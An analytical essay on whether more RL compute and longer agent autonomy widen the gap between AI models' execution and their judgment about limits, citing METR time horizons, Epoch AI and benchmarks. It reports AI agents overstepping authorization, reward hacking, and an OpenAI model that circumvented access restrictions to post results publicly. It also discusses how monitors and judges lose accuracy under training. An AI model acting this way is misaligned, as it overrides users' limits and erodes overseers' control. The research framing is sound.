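Until around September 2024, reinforcement learning and the other steps after pretraining, together called post-training, used very little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the usual ratio at about a hundred to one in favour of pretraining. Developers then found ways to make post-training useful at a larger scale, in "reasoning models" that write out long chains of thought before they answer. Tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling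 pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training started so small. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. Epoch AI expected growth at that rate to last little more than a year, because tripling post-training compute would soon nearly triple the total cost of training.

The growth in RL compute is better documented than its share of the total. OpenAI has said it used ten times as much training compute for its model o3 as for o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI almost certainly meant RL compute, but the amount for o1 is unknown. Estimates differ even for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, about which DeepSeek published an unusual amount of information. Epoch AI put R1's RL at about 20% of the cost of pretraining, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan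 and colleagues, 2025) put it at 3.75% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model.

Part of the difference may come from what each counted. The cost model in Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips reach 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in RL, so a developer that split its chips' time evenly might do twice as many calculations in pretraining as in RL. All these shares also leave out the experiments before the final training run.

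Some developers have since begun using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, described a chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch three months earlier that suggested RL had caught up with pretraining. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has been more explicit. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) confirms reports that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further on the same pretrained model and used more compute for post-training than it took to pretrain the base model. In May 2026 Cursor reported that 85% of the compute behind Composer 2.5 went into "additional training and RL", so the figure covers more than RL. Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes how Cursor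 continued pretraining the same base before starting RL on the previous version, Composer 2.

Cursor's ratio is weak evidence about companies that pretrain their own models. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in January that the leading labs were concentrating on scaling RL. But OpenAI has since published a measure of how well its base models predict text, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads it as showing little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 and large gains from GPT-5.3 onward. The measure doesn't track compute, so RL's share can't be calculated from it, but it is a reason to doubt that the share always rises. Cursor is also now training a much larger model from scratch.

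Outsiders have little chance of settling the question by experiment. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly becoming too expensive for most researchers, as pretraining had been in early 2023.

### The argument that more RL widens the gap

The argument for a widening gap is that training improves whatever the developer scores, and execution is easier to score than judgment, so extra RL compute improves execution more.

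The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out a version of this for human workers in 1991, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when the employer can measure only some of them. For example, a bonus for pupils' test scores encourages teachers to spend more time on the test and less on curiosity, which the test doesn't measure.

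Suppose that a caseworker spends $e$ hours a month finishing cases and $j$ hours deciding which cases deserve attention, and that her work is worth

$$10\sqrt{e}+10\sqrt{j}$$

to her employer, so each extra hour on either part adds less than the one before. The employer can count finished cases but can't observe the deciding. On a flat wage she works 64 hours, splits them evenly because she has no reason to favour either part, and produces 113 units of value. A bonus for each finished case persuades her to work 100 hours. Deciding earns her nothing extra, so she spends all 100 on finishing cases, and produces 100 units. The employer gets 36 more hours of work and less value from it. If she had split the 100 hours evenly, she would have produced 141. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the bonuses should be on the parts that compete with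 it for the worker's attention.

The AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar claim about machines in a 2025 essay. His "verifier's rule" holds that how easy it is to train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. Verification is easy when people agree on what a good answer is and can check many attempts quickly, with little noise and with a score that ranks good answers above merely acceptable ones. Making code run faster meets all of these conditions. Choosing next quarter's project meets almost none, because the result arrives months later and people will still disagree about whether the choice was good. Wei's rule is a rule of thumb and nobody has measured the proportion, but SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that when OpenAI used RL to turn GPT-4o into o1, the greatest benefits came in fields with verifiable answers.

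The labs' purchases fit the argument too. For a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that build RL environments, the simulated websites, offices and code repositories where models practise. One founder expected rapid growth in office tasks, such as filing expense reports, because labs favour work that is valuable and quantifiable.

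The economic argument depends on the parts of the job competing for the same effort. If an hour of deciding made the caseworker much faster at finishing cases, the bonus would encourage her to do both. An agent's judgment about the work often helps it execute in this way, but its judgment about limits usually competes with execution. So the argument predicts a wider gap between judgment and execution much more clearly for judgment about limits than for judgment about the work.

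### What a score for completion also teaches

RL might still improve abilities that nobody scored, if what a model learns on one task carries over to others. Ord doubts that it carries over far. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn from each kind of training. In late pretraining, a model gets about 3 bits of information from each token (a word or part of a word) that it predicts. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, it gets at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt at a hard problem can exceed 10,000 tokens, which works out to roughly 30,000 times less information per token.

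Ord hypothesizes that RL teaches a few skills in great depth, whereas pretraining taught thousands of skills that no developer had in mind. He points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, one of which was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses against a child. If he's right, judgment that developers don't score will gain little from more RL. However, his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he admits that a bit of information about whether a task succeeded may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a stranger's comment.

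There is some evidence that training carries over to skills it didn't target. SemiAnalysis notes that o3 became good at working out where a photograph was taken, although OpenAI hadn't explicitly trained it to do so. But that is an execution skill, and one example is weak evidence about judgment.

Judgment about how to do a task depends less on transfer than this suggests, because rewarding completion also rewards that judgment indirectly. In longer, more open-ended tasks, the score depends on more decisions about what to do next. But the agent can't learn from the score how to choose a worthwhile goal, because whoever wrote the task chose the goal before the run began.

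A score for completion also can't teach an agent to stop when a task is impossible. Common RL algorithms train a model by comparing several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and one warned that a task with no successes may be infeasible. Developers have good reason to discard tasks with no successes, but this also removes the infeasible ones, on which an agent could practise giving up and explaining why.

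### Rewarding the decision itself

Developers can also score decisions directly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Critical Training*, did this with successful expert runs recorded in three simulated settings: household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. At each step they asked an untrained model what it would do, and discarded the answer if it matched the expert's action. Otherwise, they showed the model both actions in random order and asked which was better. The model could reason however it liked. It earned 1 point for picking the expert's action and 0.1 for naming some other action that the simulation would accept, and it lost 0.5 if it didn't mark its choice in the required format. The model then learned to imitate the expert's actions, and finally went through ordinary RL.

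The final model never compares two actions in use, so any benefit has to come from what it learned by judging them. The scores below are averages over three training runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Household and shopping scores are success rates, and the science score is out of 100.

| Training | Household, familiar | Household, new | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then RL | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
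| Imitation, then twice as much RL | 90.0 | 89.8 | 33.4 | 20.1 |
| Judging actions, then imitation, then RL | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

Doubling the ordinary RL lowered all four scores (middle row), which is a bad sign for anyone who expects progress from more of the same training. The model that spent the same extra training time on judging actions improved on all four. Some of the gains are small. The 0.7-point gain on unfamiliar household tasks could easily be chance, and training on judging actions raised scores by an average of about 4 points across two models and three settings.

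Liu and colleagues also planted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action in the model's reasoning, on 400 pairs of household actions that it hadn't trained on. The original model then picked the better action 2% of the time, and the model that had practised judging picked it 51% of the time. This kind of resistance could help agents stay within limits, because agents in the drift benchmark often overstepped after reading a plausible remark in a record. But no action in these simulations was forbidden, so the experiment shows only that RL can train judgment about the next step. A developer could build similar pairs from a permitted path and a tempting shortcut, but it isn't known whether that would work as well.

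Written rubrics are another way to score decisions. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes training a small model with rubrics that scored each turn of a run on qualities such as correct tool use and whether the turn produced useful information. The rate of faulty actions fell by about 20% during training, and the overall task score rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The training also rewarded completion, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the rubrics. This stage was also limited to fairly easy tasks with short runs, which leave less to decide.

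Rewards can also teach a model when to admit that it doesn't know. According to TBPN Digest's *Max Schwarzer on GPT-5's post-training breakthrough* (2025), a summary of an interview with an OpenAI researcher, the company changed GPT-5's reward to penalise false assertions, and the model became much more honest about uncertainty than o3. This is a developer's account of its own product on launch day, but the arithmetic behind the change is simple. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs $c$, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if

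$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty for errors, a model should always guess. With a penalty of $c=1$, it should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with $c=4$, when it is more than 80% sure. The same calculation applies to deciding whether to act without permission, with asking the user in place of saying "I don't know", but scoring that decision requires knowing what the user would have allowed.

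In a simulated office, a program can detect an agent's oversteps as easily as it checks a spreadsheet, because the designer decides which records are off limits and the software logs every record the agent opens. Cao and colleagues' benchmark used such a program. AuthorizationBench used a language model to judge oversteps, and even its verdicts nearly always matched a person's. This undermines the premise that judgment is hard to score, at least for oversteps in tasks whose boundaries somebody has written down.

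RL would also have good behaviour to reinforce. On the tasks where Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes overstepped, it did so in about 86% of attempts and stayed within bounds in the rest. If every such task carried the same risk, a batch of eight attempts would include at least one restrained attempt about 70% of the time, which would let the algorithm compare restrained attempts with overstepping ones. OpenAI has probably already trained for scope, which would explain Astra's perfect result on the company's own scope test, but AISI's results show that Astra still oversteps in other situations.

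### Where judges fail

A judge that is accurate in a test can become less accurate in training, because training rewards the model for exploiting whatever the judge misses. Reward hacking, as this problem is called, was the most consistent concern among Barber and Denain's respondents. For example, a model may search the web for the solution or find the fix in a later version of the code repository. The respondents also said that new graders rarely work on the first attempt, although models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

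Some algebra shows how good a judge has to be. Suppose that an agent completes a task with probability $q$ by a forbidden shortcut and $p$ by the permitted path, that completion earns 1, and that the judge subtracts a penalty $F$ for any overstep it reports. It reports a share $d$ of real oversteps and wrongly reports a share $w$ of innocent runs. Training then favours the permitted path if

$$(d-w)\,F>q-p$$

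Suppose $q=0.9$ and $p=0.7$, and a mediocre judge catches 60% of oversteps and wrongly flags 10% of innocent runs. Even with this judge, any penalty above 0.4 pushes the model toward restraint. Better execution also lowers the penalty needed. If the model improves until $q=0.98$ and $p=0.95$, any penalty above 0.06 is enough.

The judge's catch rate, $d$, doesn't stay at 60%, because oversteps the judge misses still earn the full reward and training shifts the model towards them. If $d$ drops to 20%, the penalty has to exceed 2. The developer can't keep raising the penalty, because false alarms penalize honest attempts too. On a hard task that the permitted path completes only 10% of the time, a penalty above 1 makes doing nothing the best policy. A developer could end up with an agent that refuses difficult work and oversteps in ways that nobody is checking for.

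A judge also needs a standard to apply. The model learns the rubric author's view of what an ordinary request permits, which some customers will find too strict.

The hard part of training judgment about the work is knowing which decision was better. Liu and colleagues assumed that the expert's action beat the model's. They defend this for their simulations, where the untrained models were far worse than the experts, but it would be a poor assumption at the frontier. If Anthropic had trained a model on the moments when its researchers took detours, treating their choices as the right answers, the model would have learned to take the detours too. A developer could instead base the reward on hindsight, which Anthropic's judge had, but hindsight reveals only the outcome of the path somebody actually took.

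Developers who can't build a reliable judge can instead use supervised fine-tuning on a few good runs. One of Barber and Denain's respondents said this is more practical where good examples are easy to produce and good graders are not. However, the model doesn't learn from the consequences of its own actions, a weakness that *SENTINEL* describes.

### More compute with the same mix of rewards

If a developer uses ten times as much RL compute and keeps the same mix of rewards, whatever rewards it has for judgment also get ten times as much compute. Whether the gap between judgment and execution widens or narrows therefore depends on how the developer divides the compute among rewards and how much each kind of reward improves the model with the compute it gets, rather than on RL's share of the compute.

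Even if RL improves total completion and clean success by the same proportion, the gap between them can widen by some measures. Suppose a model completes 70% of its tasks and 70% of those completions are clean. Its clean success rate is then 49%, which is 21 points short of its total completion rate. If RL raises total completion to 90% and the proportion of completions that are clean stays the same, clean success rises to 63% but the shortfall widens to 27 points, so customers get more clean work and also more oversteps. To keep the shortfall at 21 points, the developer would have to raise the proportion of clean completions to about 77%. Halving the shortfall would require about 88%.

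Larger training budgets make careful scoring more affordable. Barber and Denain report that labs usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a task, and they cite an estimate that training on one task uses about $2,400 of compute. If a developer spent ten times as much on compute, or $24,000 per task, doubling a $2,000 task budget to pay for a better rubric would add less than 8% to the total. Scarce expertise is a more serious obstacle than money, since Barber and Denain's respondents said the main limit on growth was finding people to manage task writers and check their work.

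### If the returns to RL slow down

All of this assumes that extra RL compute keeps producing gains. Ord argues that scaling RL will soon cost too much to continue. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a hard school mathematics competition. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think with when it answers (inference) raises its score from about 20% to about 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raises it only from about 33% to about 66%. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore adds about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching the gain from two tenfold increases in inference would take about four in RL, or 10,000 times the RL compute.

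A later chart for o3 supports the estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. The version of *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025) that Ord deposited at Oxford is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

Scaling up RL nevertheless added little to total training compute at first, because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase brings it to 10% and raises the total by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, a factor of 5.5. Ord concludes that developers might manage one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 without greatly raising the total, and that after this most gains will have to come from letting models think for longer.

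Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence is too thin for a figure like 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of the o1 charts, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Small differences in the slope estimates change the answer. A rise of exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase implies about 4,300 times as much RL, and the o3 chart implies about 7,400 times as much.

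Epoch AI also argues that RL has probably become more efficient since o1. It cites experiments by Khatri and colleagues, in which an improved method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older standard method, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. If better methods doubled Ord's slope, his 10,000-fold increase in compute would shrink to about 100-fold, the same as for inference. Epoch AI adds that developers have put much of their effort since o3 into new fields, so slow returns in mathematics may not predict returns elsewhere.

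Khatri and colleagues studied the slowdown directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on maths problems with checkable answers. They found that performance follows a curve

$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

where $R_C$ is the share of problems solved after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting share, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling depends on the method. In one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52% to 61%. On a fixed set of problems, though, every method eventually stops improving.

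This suggests that slower returns to execution could narrow the gap if developers respond by moving compute to judgment. Suppose that $B=1$ and that training for execution has used nine times its $C_{\text{mid}}$, achieving 90% of the possible gain. Doubling that compute brings it to about 95%. Suppose also that training for judgment follows the same curve but has used only half of its $C_{\text{mid}}$, achieving a third of the possible gain. Doubling that compute brings it to a half, with an eighteenth of the additional compute. A developer that valued both kinds of improvement equally would use its next compute on judgment. The curve comes from maths problems and may not fit judgment, and the developer needs a trustworthy judge before it can use the compute. Still, the calculation shows why the unequal-measurement argument is strongest while returns to execution are high.

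Developers could instead rely on longer thinking, as Ord expects, which might widen the gap between how well models carry out tasks and how well they respect users' limits. Extra thinking raises scores on hard problems, but it barely changed the overstep rate in AuthorizationBench. A better-trained model might still use the time to consider what the user had allowed. Cost is unlikely to hold developers back for long. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, so ordinary customers can soon afford long runs that only a few can pay for at first.

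## What happens as agents work for longer without a check

Autonomy is how much an agent does between human checks. It grows when users hand over longer tasks, which they tend to do once agents can finish them. Its effect on judgment depends mainly on how many decisions an agent makes between checks and how often those decisions are bad.

### The length of task that agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known figures on task length. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR times professionals on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives an agent several attempts at each task, and fits a curve

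$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. A year later, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that by May the tasks were too easy for the best models, and that METR warned it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news story relaying The Information's account of the update, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other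 recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

METR first estimated that agents' time horizons double every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's longer January 2026 task set, calculates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute.

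The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis without assuming that the human completion times were exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long are nearly the same difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models are now well past that range, so it can't explain the recent growth in their horizons.

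A horizon of 12 hours describes how much human work an agent can replace, not how long it works alone, because agents usually finish a task much faster than people do, according to METR's January post about the measure's limitations (METR, 2026). The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons in other fields can be very different, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and operating a computer. None of the tasks METR was then using involved a conversation with a person, so the horizons don't measure whether an agent asks when it should.

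### Half the time and four times in five

A user who wants the work to succeed four times in five needs to know the 80% horizon. For Opus 4.6, METR's 80% horizon was a little over one hour, about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

Part of that difference comes from the curve. Strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. Other reasonable curves for recent models lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Even with both of the largest corrections, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon would still be less than a third of its 50% horizon.

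METR notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because failures are serious and hard to spot. Nobody can yet measure how long a task agents can complete that reliably. METR estimates that measuring this at a 99% success rate would require about 300 very different tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair.

Figures from real work are lower still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update on AI's role in the company's own research, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The tasks that agents complete about half the time are therefore around three hours long, far short of a work week. Naam argues in *The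 Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

Some of the difference probably comes from how the two measure human time. METR times people who are new to a task, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code, so a three-hour task at OpenAI could be much longer on METR's scale. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, and METR found in its first paper that agents do worse on messy tasks. So the doubling time is good evidence that agents are quickly becoming able to do longer tasks, but not that users can safely leave them alone for a week.

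### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent makes $n$ decisions in a run, and each has the same independent chance $p$ of being an overstep. The chance that it avoids overstepping every time is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one overstep is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Decisions in the run | $p=1\%$ | $p=0.5\%$ | $p=0.1\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 200 | 87% | 63% | 18% |
| 2,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 86% |

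If a new model is half as likely as the old one to overstep on each decision, with $p$ at 0.5% instead of 1%, but makes 200 decisions in a run instead of 20, the chance of at least one overstep rises from 18% to 63%. To keep it at 18%, $p$ would have to fall to about 0.1%. When $p$ is small, the chance depends almost entirely on $p$ multiplied by the number of decisions, $n$, so a run with ten times as many decisions needs a $p$ ten times lower to keep the same chance.

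If the number of decisions grows in proportion to task length, and users lengthen their tasks as fast as horizons grow, then a horizon that doubles every four months requires $p$ to halve every four months, an eightfold improvement each year. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the required improvement is tenfold. Both conditions are uncertain, because agents often write in one step what a person would write in many, and a cautious user might keep giving a better model the same short tasks.

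The value of $p$ also depends heavily on the situation. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs that lasted at most 35 steps, which implies an error rate of at least 0.6% per step. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or 0.002%, which is almost 300 times lower. The two figures count different things, but much of the difference is probably because every benchmark task includes a temptation to overstep, while most office work has little.

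The formula can also make long runs look worse than they are, because it counts bad runs and a long run contains more work. At an error rate of 0.5%, one run of 200 decisions contains one overstep on average, and ten runs of 20 decisions also contain one in total. Dividing the work into short runs lets a person discover a mistake before the agent has built much on it and before it becomes permanent, though it doesn't make the agent more careful.

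In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 695 documented incidents involving AI agents and sorted them by whether the user took part in each of the agent's contributions or the agent took the lead. All 12 kinds of failure they identified occurred at both levels of autonomy. But the high-autonomy incidents include actions that nobody could undo and harm to people who had never used the agent. In one case, an Amazon agent assigned to fix a bug took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The collection can't show how often such failures happen, because it contains only those that became public and no successful runs to compare them with.

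Checks also become less useful as agents improve. Wang and colleagues cite research on automation which found that people who approve a machine's recommendations come to accept them without much scrutiny. The research also found that the better a system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. So a user who checks a good agent every 20 decisions may catch a smaller share of its mistakes than she would with a worse agent.

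### Why errors don't behave like coin flips

METR's data show that errors aren't independent. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third of them, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt had been a coin flip, only about 3% of tasks would have produced six identical results, instead of two-thirds. In the drift benchmark by Cao and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6's oversteps clustered similarly by task.

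Forecasts about longer runs depend heavily on why an agent oversteps. Suppose testers find that an agent oversteps in 18% of runs that last 20 decisions. One explanation is that it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each decision, in which case it would overstep in 87% of runs that last 200 decisions. Another is that it misunderstands what the user permitted at the start of 18% of tasks and makes no other mistakes, in which case the figure at 200 decisions would still be 18%. A test of short runs can't distinguish the two explanations. Frequent checks would help with the first kind of agent, while the second kind only needs to ask the user one good question before it begins.

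Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a version of the simple formula, with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would take on the task, fits METR's results fairly well. Each agent then has a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

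Hamilton (2026) tested this assumption with a more flexible curve, which statisticians use to study how long patients or machine parts survive. The chance of getting through a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t)=e^{-(\lambda t)^{k}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the overall failure rate and $k$ sets how that rate changes as the task goes on. If $k$ is 1, the rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If $k$ is below 1, the agent is most likely to fail early, and the risk per minute falls for an agent that survives. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted this in February 2026 and withdrew his hypothesis, citing a typical value of about 0.6 for AI agents.

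These values of $k$ give the following success rates for an AI agent and a person who have the same 50% horizon:

| Task length | Constant failure rate ($k=1$) | AI agent ($k=0.6$) | Human ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Half the horizon | 71% | 63% | 59% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

OpenAI's figures from real research fit this revision better than the original. Tasks of four to eight hours are about twice as long as tasks of two to four hours, so if agents failed at a constant rate, their success rate on the longer tasks would be the square of their rate on the shorter ones. In October agents succeeded on 46% of the shorter tasks, so a constant failure rate would have meant 21% on the longer ones, but they succeeded on 35%. The calculation is rough, since staff may also have chosen different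 kinds of work for the longer tasks.

Hamilton found that more capable models have a lower overall failure rate, but that $k$ doesn't clearly vary with capability. He thinks the difference between humans and models suggests that people are better at correcting their errors as they go. If so, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are no better at recovering from them, and recovery is a large part of judgment about the work.

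But the data are only weak evidence that the risk falls. METR records whether a run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the falling risk is an inference from comparing short tasks with long ones. The same pattern could appear even if agents never recovered from mistakes. If an agent found some tasks easy and others hopeless, regardless of length, its success rate would hardly fall as tasks got longer, and the fitted curve would show a shrinking risk per minute. GPT-5's results look somewhat like this, with a third of the tasks always passed and a third always failed. Hamilton also points out that long tasks tend to be difficult, so nobody can separate the effects of length and difficulty, and that METR's own curve fits the data about as well as his. Ord notes that the two curves give estimates of the 99% horizon that differ by a factor of 20.

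This analysis covers only failures, so the risk of overstepping could rise over a run while the risk of failure falls. Cao and colleagues found that most oversteps came in the first half of a run, which suggests that the risk of overstepping falls too, but their runs were short.

An overstep also matters less if the agent notices and undoes it. If an agent reverses a share $r$ of its oversteps before they do any harm, the rate of lasting oversteps is $p(1-r)$. Reversing four out of five would cut a rate of 0.5% to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one lasting overstep in 200 decisions would drop from 63% to 18%. This could be easier than making the agent five times as careful, but it works only for some oversteps. An agent can restore a file from a backup, but it can't undo reading a manager's email, and reading unneeded data was the most common overstep in the drift benchmark.

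### An agent that doesn't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what the company learned from a model it built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, and OpenAI had let some of its staff use it under monitoring. According to OpenAI, earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a restriction, but the new model often kept trying to get past it.

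In one internal evaluation at OpenAI, the model had instructions to share its results only on the company's internal chat. Participants in the public benchmark it was working on are asked to post their results openly, and after about an hour the model got around the restrictions on outside access and posted its own. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own record attempts, which neither the agent nor the company could have reversed.

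OpenAI says that earlier models, which had the same conflicting instructions, gave up on posting. Their weaker execution worked as a safeguard, because an agent that gives up hands control back to a person. A more persistent agent removes some of these unplanned checks, so its autonomy can increase even if its user delegates in the same way.

Persistence also makes an agent more likely to get past a restriction. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working, an agent that tries 50 times gets through about 64% of the time, even if it is no more willing to break rules at each attempt than an agent that tries once. Users want agents to overcome many obstacles, such as a missing file or a crashed program. The agent has to tell these faults from deliberate limits, but a reward for completing the task is the same whether it gets past a fault or a limit.

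OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which challenges the assumption that $p$ stays constant. If the chance of an overstep rises steadily from 0.1% per decision to 0.5% by the 200th as the agent forgets its instructions, the chance of at least one overstep over those 200 decisions is about 45%, compared with 18% at a constant 0.1%. The user gave the instructions at the start and has no reason to think the agent has forgotten them.

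The model stayed within bounds for longer after OpenAI trained it to remember instructions over long runs. OpenAI also built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. When OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the monitor caught considerably more misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be low in severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop on that machine if the command hadn't timed out, and it's not obvious that the timeout should lower the severity rating.

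OpenAI gives no rates, so it is unclear how much worse the model's memory was on long runs or how much the training helped. The account is still more useful than most company statements about safety because it describes problems that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

### Whether long tasks teach judgment

Training agents on longer tasks may also improve their judgment. An agent can get through a ten-minute task with a poor plan, but over several days a bad early decision ruins much of the later work. Only agents that plan well, check their results and abandon bad ideas will score well on long tasks, so RL on those tasks will reinforce these habits.

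The same formula supports this argument. Let $p$ now be the chance that a decision ruins the task, so that the agent completes it with probability $(1-p)^n$. Halving $p$ from 1% to 0.5% raises the success rate from 82% to 90% on tasks of 20 decisions, and from 13% to 37% on tasks of 200. Better decisions therefore increase the reward much more on longer tasks.

The tasks can also be too long. At 2,000 decisions, even an agent with $p$ at 0.5% would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, which leaves RL almost nothing to learn from. The reward responds most strongly to a small change in $p$ when $n$ is about $1/p$, where the agent succeeds about 37% of the time. The best training tasks therefore get longer as the agent improves, so developers have a reason to keep lengthening them even if they aren't trying to teach judgment.

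The argument is convincing for judgment about the work, at least for decisions made within a task. Someone still has to choose the task and define success, and METR's November results suggest that skill at long tasks doesn't transfer easily to that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises a report on these results in MIT Technology Review. METR asked the newest models, which can complete week-long tasks with clear goals, to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But this is one result at one date, and the people who judged the designs build evaluations for a living, so the standard was high.

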